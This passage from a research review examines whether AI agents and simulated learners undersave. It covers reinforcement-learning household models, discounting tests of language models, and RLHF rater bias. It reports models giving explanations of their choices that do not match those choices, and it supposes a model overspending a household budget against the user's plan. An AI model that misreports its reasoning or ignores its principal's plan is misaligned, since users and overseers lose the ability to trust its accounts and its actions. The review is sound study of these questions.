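Over that time, the households consumed more on average than rational ones would have. They also had a higher marginal propensity to consume, the share of any extra money that a household spends. Learning from experience thus produced undersaving in agents that began without it.

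To measure the marginal propensity to consume, Kaplowitz paused the learning and compared how much each unemployed household would spend with and without a transfer worth 78% of a quarter's wages, the size of the supplement the US government added to unemployment benefits in 2020. The figures for real households come from a study of that supplement by Peter Ganong and colleagues.

| Earlier assets | Simulated learners | US households | Standard rational models |
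|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| High | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

The real households were not short of cash when the money arrived, so a borrowing limit can't easily explain why those with low earlier assets spent more of it. The simulation reproduces this gap in spending, but only if the simulated households are sorted by assets early. The table shows them about two years after Kaplowitz sorted them by their starting assets. Sorting them after five or ten quarters also gives a clear gap. After 15 quarters or more, the gap is too small to distinguish from zero, and both groups spend roughly half of the transfer.

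Among simulated households with the same current income and assets, those that had been unemployed more often in the past consumed less. Ulrike Malmendier and Leslie Sheng Shen found the same pattern, which they call scarring, in US household surveys. The simulated effect is about a seventh as large as theirs (−0.038 against −0.280), though the two may not be directly comparable because the survey data come at two-year intervals and the simulation is quarterly.

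Unemployment makes a household consume less but spend more of a windfall, and both effects come from the way the network generalises. When a household loses its job, it lowers its estimate of the value of its current level of savings. The network can't change that estimate alone, so the estimates for higher levels of savings fall too, but by less the further away they are. The curve relating savings to value becomes steeper, which makes an extra unit of saving look more worthwhile, so the household consumes less. The curve also bends more, so the benefit of further saving drops off faster as savings grow. A household that receives a large transfer soon reaches the point where saving more seems to bring little, and it spends the rest.

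Kaplowitz illustrates this with a simple formula for the estimated value of having an amount a saved, g₀ + g₁a + g₂a². A higher g₁ makes the curve steeper, and a more negative g₂ makes it bend more. With log utility and a discount factor of 0.96, the household chooses its consumption c so that

1/c = 0.96 × (g₁ + 2g₂a),

where a is whatever it has left. Suppose it has 5 units to divide between consumption and saving, and then receives a sixth.

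| Value curve | Consumption out of 5 units | Share of the sixth unit consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Original (g₁ = 1, g₂ = −0.02) | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Steeper (g₁ = 1.3, g₂ = −0.02) | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| More bent (g₁ = 1, g₂ = −0.05) | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Both (g₁ = 1.3, g₂ = −0.05) | 1.14 | 0.12 |

Only the combination both lowers consumption and raises the share of the windfall that the household spends. Kaplowitz also solved the problem exactly for a household that was only pessimistic, greatly overestimating its risk of unemployment. That household consumed less, as expected, but it also spent less of any extra money.

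Whether a learner consumes too much or too little depends on luck. In another experiment, two learners started with the same assets, and one was then unemployed for four quarters in a row while the other kept its job. The unlucky learner came to consume less than a rational household would at low levels of wealth, while the lucky one came to consume more than a rational household would at every level of wealth. The lucky learner had never experienced the unemployment that its reserve was for, so it undervalued the reserve.

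The errors seem to fade with time. In a long simulation, the household's policy had moved away from the rational one after 10 quarters, but most of the systematic error was gone after 240 quarters (60 years). This is only one run, and the learning steps shrink slightly too slowly for the standard proof of convergence to apply.

These households look impatient because they spend half of a windfall that a rational household would mostly save, which is a form of as-if discounting. If an AI agent used half of every addition to its compute budget, its developers could not conclude from this that it was present-biased. They could learn more by checking how its compute use changed after a run of bad luck. As Kaplowitz notes, present bias alone would explain the households' high spending but not the scarring that follows bad luck.

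### How learners get stuck

Errors are larger in *An Economy of Neural Networks* (Kuriksha, 2021). Its learners face a similar problem, with one decision a year and 20 possible levels of productivity, which determine their wages. Their networks map current wealth and productivity directly to an amount to save, without estimating values. Each learner lives for 100 years and starts with a policy of keeping its savings constant. For the first 20 years, a rational parent makes the learner's decisions while the learner adjusts its own policy to the situations that arise.

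To improve its policy, the learner goes back over remembered years and asks whether it would have been better off saving more. The answer depends on the sign of

γ(1 + r) × marginal utility next year − marginal utility this year,

where r is the interest rate. If the result is positive, the learner changes its weights to save more in that situation, and if it is negative, to save less. In this model, the marginal utility of consuming c is 1/c². A learner that consumes 1.2 units one year and 0.8 the next gets a result of about 0.85, a strong signal that it should have saved more.

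Kuriksha compared two types of learner with rational households. The more limited type had a smaller network and a shorter memory, took fewer learning steps, and spent less time considering situations outside its own experience.

| | More limited learners | Less limited learners | Rational households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 37 | 105 | none |
| Learning steps per year | 50 | 200 | none |
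| Share with almost no savings | 15.7% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Share of those still in that position four years later | 84.5% | 52.6% | 32.1% |
| Extra consumption needed to make up for mistakes | 13.6% | 4.3% | 0% |

"Almost no savings" means less than two months' wages. Many of these learners had become stuck. Suppose the network's output is to save −3 units. The learner can't borrow, so it saves zero. If a slight change in the weights moves the output to −2.99, the learner still saves zero and consumes the same amount. It gets no signal that one setting is better than the other, so it stops learning, even though it consumes too much in good years and too little in bad ones. Language models trained with GRPO face a similar problem when every attempt at a task fails and earns the same reward.

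Other learners save far too much, and they can get stuck because mistakes matter less to the rich. If the learner in the example above consumed 12 units and then 8, instead of 1.2 and 0.8, its mistake would be proportionally the same but the signal would be a hundred times weaker. A wealthy learner that consumes too little therefore corrects itself very slowly while its wealth keeps growing. Kuriksha had to cap savings at about twice the highest level any rational household reached.

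Over-saving can also reinforce itself. A learner that plans to save heavily next year expects to consume little then, so the marginal utility of next year's consumption looks high, which makes saving more this year seem wise too. Kuriksha weakened this effect with a standard remedy, having the learner predict next year's saving from an older, slowly updated copy of its policy. On average, the learners still ended up with more wealth than rational households would have had, whereas Kaplowitz's learners tended to consume too much.

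Some learners never responded to changes in productivity, and others ignored only the rare high levels. They saved the same amount in good years as in ordinary ones, so they consumed all of any wage increase. This resembles human inattention, but these learners faced no penalty for paying attention. Their initial policy ignored productivity, and they encountered high levels too rarely to learn a better response.

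Learners were also worse at handling situations they had rarely experienced. Those with poor parents made larger mistakes when they imagined being rich and were more likely to end up with extreme wealth, while those with rich parents were more likely to end up with nothing. An AI agent trained only on small budgets might mishandle a large one for the same reason, by spending either too much or too little.

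These failures were avoidable. When Kuriksha gave learners a larger network, 10,000 learning steps a year and examples spread evenly over all levels of wealth, the learners shown in the paper came very close to the best policy by the end of their lives. Each took a million learning steps, compared with 5,000 for each of the more limited learners.

### Learners that approach the best policy

Learners can also get close to the best saving policy without being told how saving works. In *Learning from zero* (Shi, 2022), agents start with random networks and no information about their own preferences. They learn their preferences by choosing what share of their resources to consume and observing the utility that follows. One network makes the choice and another estimates its long-run value. Whatever an agent doesn't consume becomes capital, which produces its resources for the next period. The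 best policy is to save 39.6% of resources in every period.

The outcome depended on how much the agents explored, meaning how much random variation Shi added to their choices. Among agents trained for the same length of time, one that explored moderately learned a policy very close to the best one. In a test where the economy changed permanently, an agent that explored little consumed almost everything, and one that explored a lot saved almost everything. Too little exploration can produce undersaving because an agent that rarely saves has few chances to learn what saving would bring.

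In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) trained simulated households to choose how much to consume and how much to work. In the simplest version, where capital lasts only one period, a single household should consume 65.8% of its wealth, and it settled near that figure after about 10,000 steps. When capital wore out by only 2.5% per period, the household needed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. If a period is a quarter of a year, as is usual at that rate of wear, even 10,000 steps amount to 2,500 years.

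Gabriele and colleagues then trained 20 households together in an economy with booms, slumps and unemployment. Before training, the households accumulated very little capital. After about two million updates, they had built up much more, and the economy's total capital followed the same kind of regular path as in the standard solution. However, wealth was less unequal than in the standard solution, with a Gini index of 0.18 instead of 0.25 (0 means perfect equality).

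In a further test, some households earned no return on their capital, and they learned to consume nearly everything they had. They had less reason to save because saving earned nothing, but they also had no wages while unemployed, which is a strong reason to hold some reserve. Gabriele and colleagues did not compare the households' behaviour with an exact solution, so it is unclear how much of their low saving was a mistake.

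Learning is much easier for agents that already understand their own finances. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), households started with full knowledge of their budgets and of the probability of each change in their income. They had to learn only how interest rates and other prices behave, which they did from simulated histories of the economy. When prices followed a known process, a conventional method could find the best policy, and the learned policy was almost indistinguishable from it. Training took about 290 rounds and 39 seconds in that case, and about 440 to 500 rounds and at most three and a half minutes in the full economies.

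Even these learners were less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Yang and colleagues normally used 512 simulated histories in each round. When they used only 24, separate training runs produced noticeably different policies, especially for wealthy households, which seldom appeared in the simulations. Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to solve economic models and do not claim that people learn this way.

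### How much experience saving takes

The studies count experience in different units, so the figures below can't be ranked directly.

| Study | Starting point | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplowitz | Rational policy | 50 quarters | Consumes too much on average |
| Kaplowitz, one long run | Rational policy | 240 quarters | Most systematic error gone |
| Kuriksha, more limited learners | Keeps savings constant | 5,000 learning steps over 100 years | Many save nothing or far too much |
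| Kuriksha, favourable settings | Keeps savings constant | 1 million learning steps over 100 years | Very close to the best policy |
| Shi, moderate exploration | Random | About 150 training episodes | Close to the best policy |
| Gabriele and colleagues, one household | Random | 10,000 to 100,000 steps | Close to the best policy |
| Gabriele and colleagues, 20 households | Random | About 2 million updates | Similar to the standard solution |
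| Yang and colleagues | Knows its own finances | 290 to 500 rounds of 512 histories | Nearly identical to the standard solution |

An episode can contain many periods. According to Kuriksha, agents in an earlier paper by Shi on the same problem needed hundreds of thousands or millions of periods to learn to behave rationally.

Optimisation can therefore remove undersaving, given enough experience of enough different situations. This supports the argument that training would make AI agents better savers than people, since a developer can run millions of simulated working lives and a person gets only one. But during training the learner goes through long stretches of saving far too little or far too much, and training may stop during one of them. More training is not always enough, because a learner in the save-nothing trap has no signal to learn from. In the studies where learners escaped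 such traps, they relied on exploration, on examples from outside their own lives or on built-in knowledge. To teach an agent to manage budgets well, a developer could similarly train it on some tasks that begin with unusually large budgets and others that begin with almost nothing.

The learners' failure rates in these papers are a poor guide to how often AI agents would fail. Kaplowitz and Kuriksha wanted to explain the odd behaviour of real households, and Kuriksha limited the learners on purpose. Gabriele et al. and Yang et al. wanted to reproduce known solutions, so they chose methods that would find them.

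### Why language models may differ

Large language models differ from these learners in size, inputs and prior knowledge. Kuriksha's more limited learners have 37 weights and receive the only two facts that matter, their wealth and their productivity. A language model working on a long project must find the relevant facts in many pages of text, and may miss that its budget is running low. Some of Kuriksha's learners ignored one of their two inputs, so a language model could overlook even more. But it may already have learned from its training text that people should save for emergencies, which Shi's agents had to learn from scratch.

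The timing of rewards also differs. A simulated household receives utility in every period, so a shortage lowers its reward immediately. A language-model agent that receives a single reward at the end of its task has a harder credit assignment problem, and a shortage after the episode doesn't affect its reward.

The households also face the same problem repeatedly. Kuriksha points out that this kind of learning suits repeated decisions in a stable world but not once-in-a-lifetime choices, such as whether to go to university. Many projects people give AI agents are new in some respect, so an agent may have to apply a general rule about reserves to a case it has never practised, an ability the household studies don't test.

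The simulated learners never had present bias. Their results show that an agent can undersave without human-like preferences, and that optimisation can correct the undersaving. A language model may have learned present bias from human text, and only experiments on language models can show whether training removes it.

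## Tests of patience in language models

Researchers have tested language models for human-like impatience mainly with questions that psychologists designed for people. Each question offers a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A model that learned from human text might answer as an impatient person would, or it might answer like a financial adviser, since that text also contains plenty of advice to save.

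### How the test works

The psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues developed a version with 27 questions, the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. One question offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. The scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, so an amount A due in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, and less patient people have a higher k. The two payments are equally attractive when k = (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day, so someone who takes the $31 has a k above 0.25. Other questions have different break-even values of k, and a person's score is the k consistent with the most answers.

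The score measures how patient the person is. $100 due in 100 days is worth $43 today to someone with k = 0.013 and $80 to someone with k = 0.0025. But the questionnaire can't show the shape of the discount curve, because its scoring assumes a hyperbola. To find the shape, a researcher has to measure what a reward is worth at many delays and see which curve fits best.

A patient agent can still discount hyperbolically. Suppose one agent has a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.001 per day, while another discounts by a steady 1% a day. A reward delayed by 100 days keeps 91% of its value for the hyperbolic agent and only 37% for the steady one. Yet only the hyperbolic agent, which is far more patient, changes its preference as the payments get closer. It prefers $102 in 1,030 days to $100 in 1,000 days, but after 1,000 days it takes the $100 immediately rather than wait another 30 days for the $102.

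To establish present bias, a study must make the same offer at different distances from the present, because neither k nor the shape of the curve is enough. None of the four main studies of language models described here did this.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

An early study found language models less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants who earned tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number one month to three years later. The extra tokens amounted to 5% to 200% interest a year. Goli and Singh asked the questions in 22 languages and reversed the order of the options half the time, because models tend to favour whichever option comes first. They also wrote an opening reply in which the model agreed to take part, because without it the models sometimes answered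 that an AI has no preferences.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time and GPT-4 16% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose to wait about as often at 5% interest as at 200%, though it did treat more tokens as better when both rewards came at the same time. Goli and Singh describe its preferences as lexicographic, meaning that it chooses the earlier reward and compares the amounts only if the dates are the same. No value of k can describe such choices, since a discounter with any k will wait if the later reward is large enough.

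GPT-4 did respond to interest. When the rewards were in US dollars, its choices implied a discount rate of 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier studies of people. When Goli and Singh asked it to think step by step before answering, it chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, more than twice as often as without that instruction. In most languages, it still looked less patient than people.

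The language of the question affected the answers. GPT-4 chose to wait 29% of the time when asked in Malay and 5% when asked in Russian. Both models are several generations old, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording.

### Newer models look more patient than people

Models appear much more patient in a more recent study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, which mainly examines how a small language model represents time internally. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Kirby's questionnaire to two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters), and to versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

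| Group | k per day | Answers that agree with this k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% |

By this measure, the models discount the future five to eight times less steeply than the human controls in Kirby's research, who had no drug addiction. But the "default" instruction told the two Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances, not as themselves, so their low k shows that they portray an ordinary adult as more patient than real adults are. When the models were told to be a heroin user in treatment, k rose to 0.0041 and 0.0025, still far below the figure for real patients.

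Language models seemed less patient than people in 2023 and more patient in 2026 largely because of differences between the groups of people they were compared with. Converting each estimate into the present value of $100 due in a year makes this clear.

| Group | Estimate | Value today of $100 due in a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Goli and Singh's dollar test | 119% a year | $46 |
| People in earlier dollar studies | 4% to 30% a year | $77 to $96 |
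| Qwen3-4B | k = 0.0025 | $52 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | k = 0.0016 | $63 |
| Kirby's human controls | k = 0.013 | $17 |

The newer models are only somewhat more patient than GPT-4, while the two groups of people differ greatly in patience. The conversion is rough, because Kirby's questions involve small sums and delays of up to several months, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Still, whether a model is more or less patient than people depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

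### Looking for the switching point

Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not confirm the low values of k when they examined each question more closely. They kept today's payment and the delay fixed and varied the later payment, up to 20 times today's, until they found the amount at which the model changed its answer. Each such amount gives a separate estimate of k.

Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, seven times the value from the questionnaire and higher than the human controls' 0.013. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching point as extreme impatience, but a model that waited for any amount wouldn't have one either. Either way, a model with a stable k of 0.0016 would have switched on every question, at an amount slightly above today's payment.

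Written reasoning had opposite effects on the two models. The researchers asked each model to reason briefly about the choice before it answered.

| Model and role | Switching points without reasoning | Switching points with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | 26 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | 8 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

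Reasoning made Qwen3-4B consistently choose the immediate money, even when the choice was between $31 today and $620 in a week. Its responses repeated stock phrases about immediate access and opportunities. When the delayed amount was $85, its response gave inflation as a reason not to wait the week. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B more responsive to the amounts, but also unusually patient in the role of a heroin user. In that role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote that delaying gratification might support its recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately.

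The reasoning didn't always lead to the answer. In one case, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later amount was $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times.

These were short passages of reasoning from small models. Longer reasoning seems to help when training has prepared a model for it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared several families of models with reasoning on and off. The models' choices were more consistent with reasoning on. For example, a model that preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to prefer A to C. The reasoning models also tended to pick the option with the highest expected payoff, unless the researchers told them to do something else.

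An agent that only maximised expected dollars would always wait for a larger guaranteed payment, so it would look perfectly patient, though it might be ignoring the delay. Tak and colleagues report that the models only partly accounted for money losing value over time. A low k could therefore reflect inattention to the delay rather than concern for the future.

### Investments with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also set a task in which some answers are wrong however patient the model is. The model must choose between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts give a deadline and ask for the option that brings the greatest benefit by then. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

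The researchers combined ten deadline settings (including no deadline), three amounts, two styles of label, two orders and eight descriptions of the situation. This made 960 prompts, which they gave to 30 models. The table shows how often four of the models chose the investment that couldn't pay out in time.

| Model | 1-year deadline | 2-year deadline | 5-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% |
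| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 55% | 82% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% |

The study's main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, is a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without a separate reasoning stage. It nearly always picked whichever investment came first in the prompt, so its rate of about 50% was not the result of random guessing. With a two-year deadline, reversing the order of the investments changed its answer every time. The size of the reward had almost no effect.

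In 95% to 100% of cases, several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the investment that could pay out before the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reasoned their way to these choices, and suggest that they apply a crude rule of choosing the short-term investment whenever the deadline is less than ten years away. A perfect reasoner would make the same choices, because the long-term investment pays out only after ten years. The evidence for a crude rule is that the answers of two smaller Claude models depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away, which is long enough for both investments to pay out. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger investment in either order, so the results don't show that it used a shortcut.

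This task is a closer test of undersaving than the questionnaire, because the prompt gives the model an objective that it can fail to meet. The small models' failure resembles inattention, because the deadline is in the prompt but doesn't affect their choices as it should. In this case the error makes the models look too patient.

Without a deadline, the task becomes an ordinary test of patience. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and both 4-billion-parameter models usually chose the ten-year investment. GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5% of the time for $100,000 and every time for the larger amounts. For a hyperbolic discounter, the $100,000 is worth the wait only if k is below about 0.0015, and the $300,000 only if k is below about 0.015. The $500,000 is worth the wait at any k, because it is 25 times as large as the $20,000 and only 20 times as far away. Choosing it is therefore not evidence of a low k.

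Averages can be misleading for the smaller Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year investment 62% of the time overall, but 100% of the time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. The overall figure mostly reflects the order of the options, so it is weak evidence of a mild preference for the long term.

### The shape of the curve

The best-known evidence on the shape of the curve comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues studied whether language models have consistent values. In one experiment, a model chose between $1,000 now and a payment of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, the researchers estimated the payment at which the model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that payment was $2,000, for example, the model valued money at that delay half as much as money now.

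The researchers then fitted two curves to the results: a hyperbola and the exponential curve that an agent with a fixed discount factor would produce. For GPT-4o, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential fitted poorly. The researchers measured models' capability by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models tended to have a lower error for the hyperbola (a correlation of −0.56) and a higher error for the exponential (a correlation of 0.71). The main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

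Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value, because a hyperbola gives more weight to distant outcomes. A hyperbola does this only compared with an exponential curve that falls equally fast at first. With k = 0.1 per day, a hyperbola reduces a reward due in a year to less than 3% of its value, so a hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show that a model is patient.

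The trend is some evidence against the argument that better training leads to steady discounting, because the more capable models moved towards the human pattern. But an unknown risk of loss or errors in valuation can produce hyperbolic discounting even without human appetites. Capable models may also be better at reproducing what they have read about people. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the values of large models grow more alike because the models share training text.

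### Objections to the method

One critic reran parts of this study and objected to its general approach of having a model choose between short descriptions of outcomes. The critic argued that a model can easily tell that nothing depends on its answer, because real tasks are longer, messier and more detailed than a questionnaire. The study's first author replied that an AI doesn't have to believe a scenario is real for researchers to learn about how it makes decisions, and defended the experiments as a valid initial analysis.

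The critic also found that the answers depended on the wording. The study had reported large differences in how much models valued lives in different countries, but these became much smaller when the critic made it explicit that only one of the two outcomes would happen. The first author accepted that a model doesn't have one set of values for every context, and added that the differences also shrank when models reasoned before answering. In the study's own checks, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes in much the same way when the researchers changed the language, punctuation or labels, or placed the question inside a long software task.

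Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. The first author thinks that a model which always picks the option in the same position may be indifferent, just as a person with no preference might always pick A. This could explain Claude Haiku 4.5's answers when there was no deadline. But it doesn't justify Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers when only one of the investments could pay out in time, because there was then a good reason to prefer that one.

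The critic's point about wording also applies to discounting, though that was not the critic's focus. In Goli and Singh's study, GPT-4's patience differed about sixfold between Malay and Russian prompts, so a discount curve measured with one wording may not hold for another.

### Changing a model's patience

If a model had a fixed level of patience, a short instruction should not change it much. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with a list of eight questions. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model had to give the number of the first question at which it would rather wait.

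The researchers then told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the discount factors that their answers implied. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time. The answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare them to random numbers.

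DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also changed their choices according to the role they were given. They favoured the later payment when told to act as a finance minister and the sooner one when told to act as a person living through a disaster. When told to act as an AI, they leaned towards the later payment. Telling them that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made little difference.

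The test is too coarse to measure patience over longer periods. A very patient model and an agent with a discount rate of 140% a year would both switch at the second question, where waiting three more weeks earns one extra cent. That rate is higher than GPT-4's in Goli and Singh's dollar test. An agent that switches at the seventh question gives up 5 cents on 20 to avoid a three-week wait. At that rate, it would value $100 due in a year at less than a dollar. Nobody would manage real savings that way, so an answer about 20 cents can't be a good guide to decisions over a year.

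Researchers can also change a model's patience without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that separates long-term from short-term choices. Adding activity along that direction made the long-term completion about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one, but adding too much made the output worse.

In a similar experiment, reported in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen changed how willing models were to take risks, without targeting patience. Making a model more risk-seeking lowered its discount rate, and making it more cautious raised it. A model may therefore refuse to wait because a delayed payment seems risky, not because it is late. Goli and Singh's records of GPT-4's reasoning also suggest this, since more of the reasoning concerned risk and uncertainty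 when the delay was longer.

### What the answers measure

A person answering the questionnaire could spend the money it describes. A language model has no use for the money, and nothing happens to it whichever option it picks, so it is unclear whether its answer expresses its own preference or a prediction of what somebody else would choose.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models to explain their answers. A DeepSeek model that had switched at the seventh question first wrote that an extra 6 cents was enough to justify the wait. When the researchers asked how it knew this, it replied that it had no personal preferences, sense of time or use for money, and that its answer came from "a model of common human decision-making". It identified the questions as a classic test of discounting, mentioned David Laibson's research on hyperbolic discounting, and wrote that it had looked for an answer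 that would seem typical of a person. When asked to choose again, it switched at the fifth question and described both answers as plausible for a human. Models from Alibaba and Google gave similar explanations.

These explanations aren't reliable evidence of how the models reached their answers. The DeepSeek model gave a different reason before the researchers pressed it, and Qwen3-4B sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other. A model can also describe itself as an imitator because it has learned that AI systems are supposed to talk that way. But imitation fits much of the other evidence, since it would explain why capable models produce more human-looking curves, why reasoning models can play a finance minister or disaster victim, and why k changes with the role.

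If the answers are imitations, they show that a model can reproduce human impatience, but not that it would overspend its own budget. The model may still imitate this impatience when nobody wants it to. If a user asks it to manage a household's spending, it might copy how households usually spend instead of following the household's plan.

The results also can't show whether training removes undersaving. A model with a high k may simply have an impatient objective, and one with a low k may be overlooking the delay. When a model's answer depends on the language of the question or the order of the options, it may have no stable preference to act against. The frontier models' success with deadlines is better evidence, because they had an objective and met it. However, those prompts gave every relevant fact in a few lines and required only a single choice. An agent that spends a budget over a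 long task has to keep noticing the deadline as it works, and its early choices determine how much it has left for later ones.

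## Comparisons across model generations and stages of training

A single test of a finished model can't show where its patience or impatience came from, so finding out whether training removes a bias requires comparing models. Older and newer models are the easiest to compare, but they differ in size, data and much else. Turning one model's written reasoning on and off changes less at once. Comparing the same model before and after a known course of training is the most informative, but few studies have done this, and those mostly looked for failings other than impatience.

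### Older and newer models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked each of 12 language models 16 questions from research on human psychology, 100 times per question. They chose three models from each of four developers: a large one, a smaller one of the same generation, and a predecessor. Ten questions test beliefs, such as judgements of probability, and have correct answers. The other six test preferences, such as whether to accept an even bet to win $110 or lose $100. An answer counts as rational if it fits standard economic theory, and as human-like if it departs from the theory the way most people do.

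More capable models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Across the four developers, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs.

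Only one of the 16 questions concerns time. The model chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. An agent that discounts at a constant rate should answer both the same way. The human-like pattern is to take the $100 today but wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away.

| Model | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
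| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

Unlike the patience questionnaires, this question can reveal present bias. But the human-like answers imply implausible impatience. A hyperbolic discounter would take the $100 today only if k were above 0.1 per day, more than 60 times the value that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found for Claude and Gemini models. The question is also a standard illustration of hyperbolic discounting, so the models may have learned the typical human answer from their training text.

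All 12 models came out between 2022 and 2024, before reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became common. The trend towards human-like preferences may not have continued in later models.

The improvement in forecasting matters more directly for saving, but it was incomplete. In another experiment, Bini and colleagues showed models a series of numbers in which each value carried over part of the previous one's distance from the average. The large models forecast the next value well, but when they forecast five steps ahead, they expected high or low values to last longer than they would, as people do. Suppose an agent's income is 20 units above average, and 40% of the difference carries over each period. After five periods, the expected difference is 0.2 units. An agent that thought 80% carried over would expect 6.6 units, and might spend money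 now that it would need later.

### Training on approval and training on outcomes

Bini and colleagues suggest that models may have developed more human-like preferences because developers relied more on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then favours answers that the reward model scores highly. Bini and colleagues suggest that beliefs improved for a different reason, because models were trained with more data and computing power.

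Their experiment can't test the conjecture about human feedback. All 12 models had received some RLHF, including the older ones that answered the preference questions less like people. The newer models also had more training data and often a different architecture.

The conjecture does point to an important difference between kinds of reward. Training on human approval rewards a plan that people like, while training on outcomes rewards a plan that works. Suppose raters compare two ways of using the 120 units, and 60% prefer the path 60, 40, 20 to the even path. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

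1 / (1 + e^(−b(score of A − score of B))),

where b represents how reliably raters choose the better answer. With b = 1, the reward model gives the early-spending path a score 0.41 higher, so training favours it. If the reward is instead the sum of log utilities, the even path wins by 0.29.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes how to correct for raters' biases by using a lower b when the preferred answer looks biased. Those comparisons then influence the reward model less. In the example, if b is 0.2 whenever a rater chose the early-spending path and 1 otherwise, the even path scores about 1.6 higher, although most raters still prefer the early-spending path. But the method depends on recognising bias correctly. If the raters had good reason to fear losing the budget, this correction would train the model to save too much.

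Human approval may not transmit much present bias. A rater usually judges a plan that someone else will carry out later, so a rater with β = 0.5 would still prefer the even path. If raters encourage undersaving, the more likely reason is that they see only the start of a task, when early spending has produced results and a reserve has not yet been useful.

Outcome-based training can correct a choice only if the task defines success. A question about whether a model prefers $100 today or $110 tomorrow has no right answer, so training could make the model much better at managing budgets without changing how it answers such questions.

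### The same model with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues tested whether written reasoning makes models discount more sensibly. Their Qwen3 models have the same weights whether reasoning is on or off, so any difference comes from the reasoning rather than extra training. They also compared the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo3-7B, which differ in their post-training.

The models made choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days, with delays of up to 180 days. The researchers then estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on the delay d and the extra payment r, measured as a fraction of the earlier payment:

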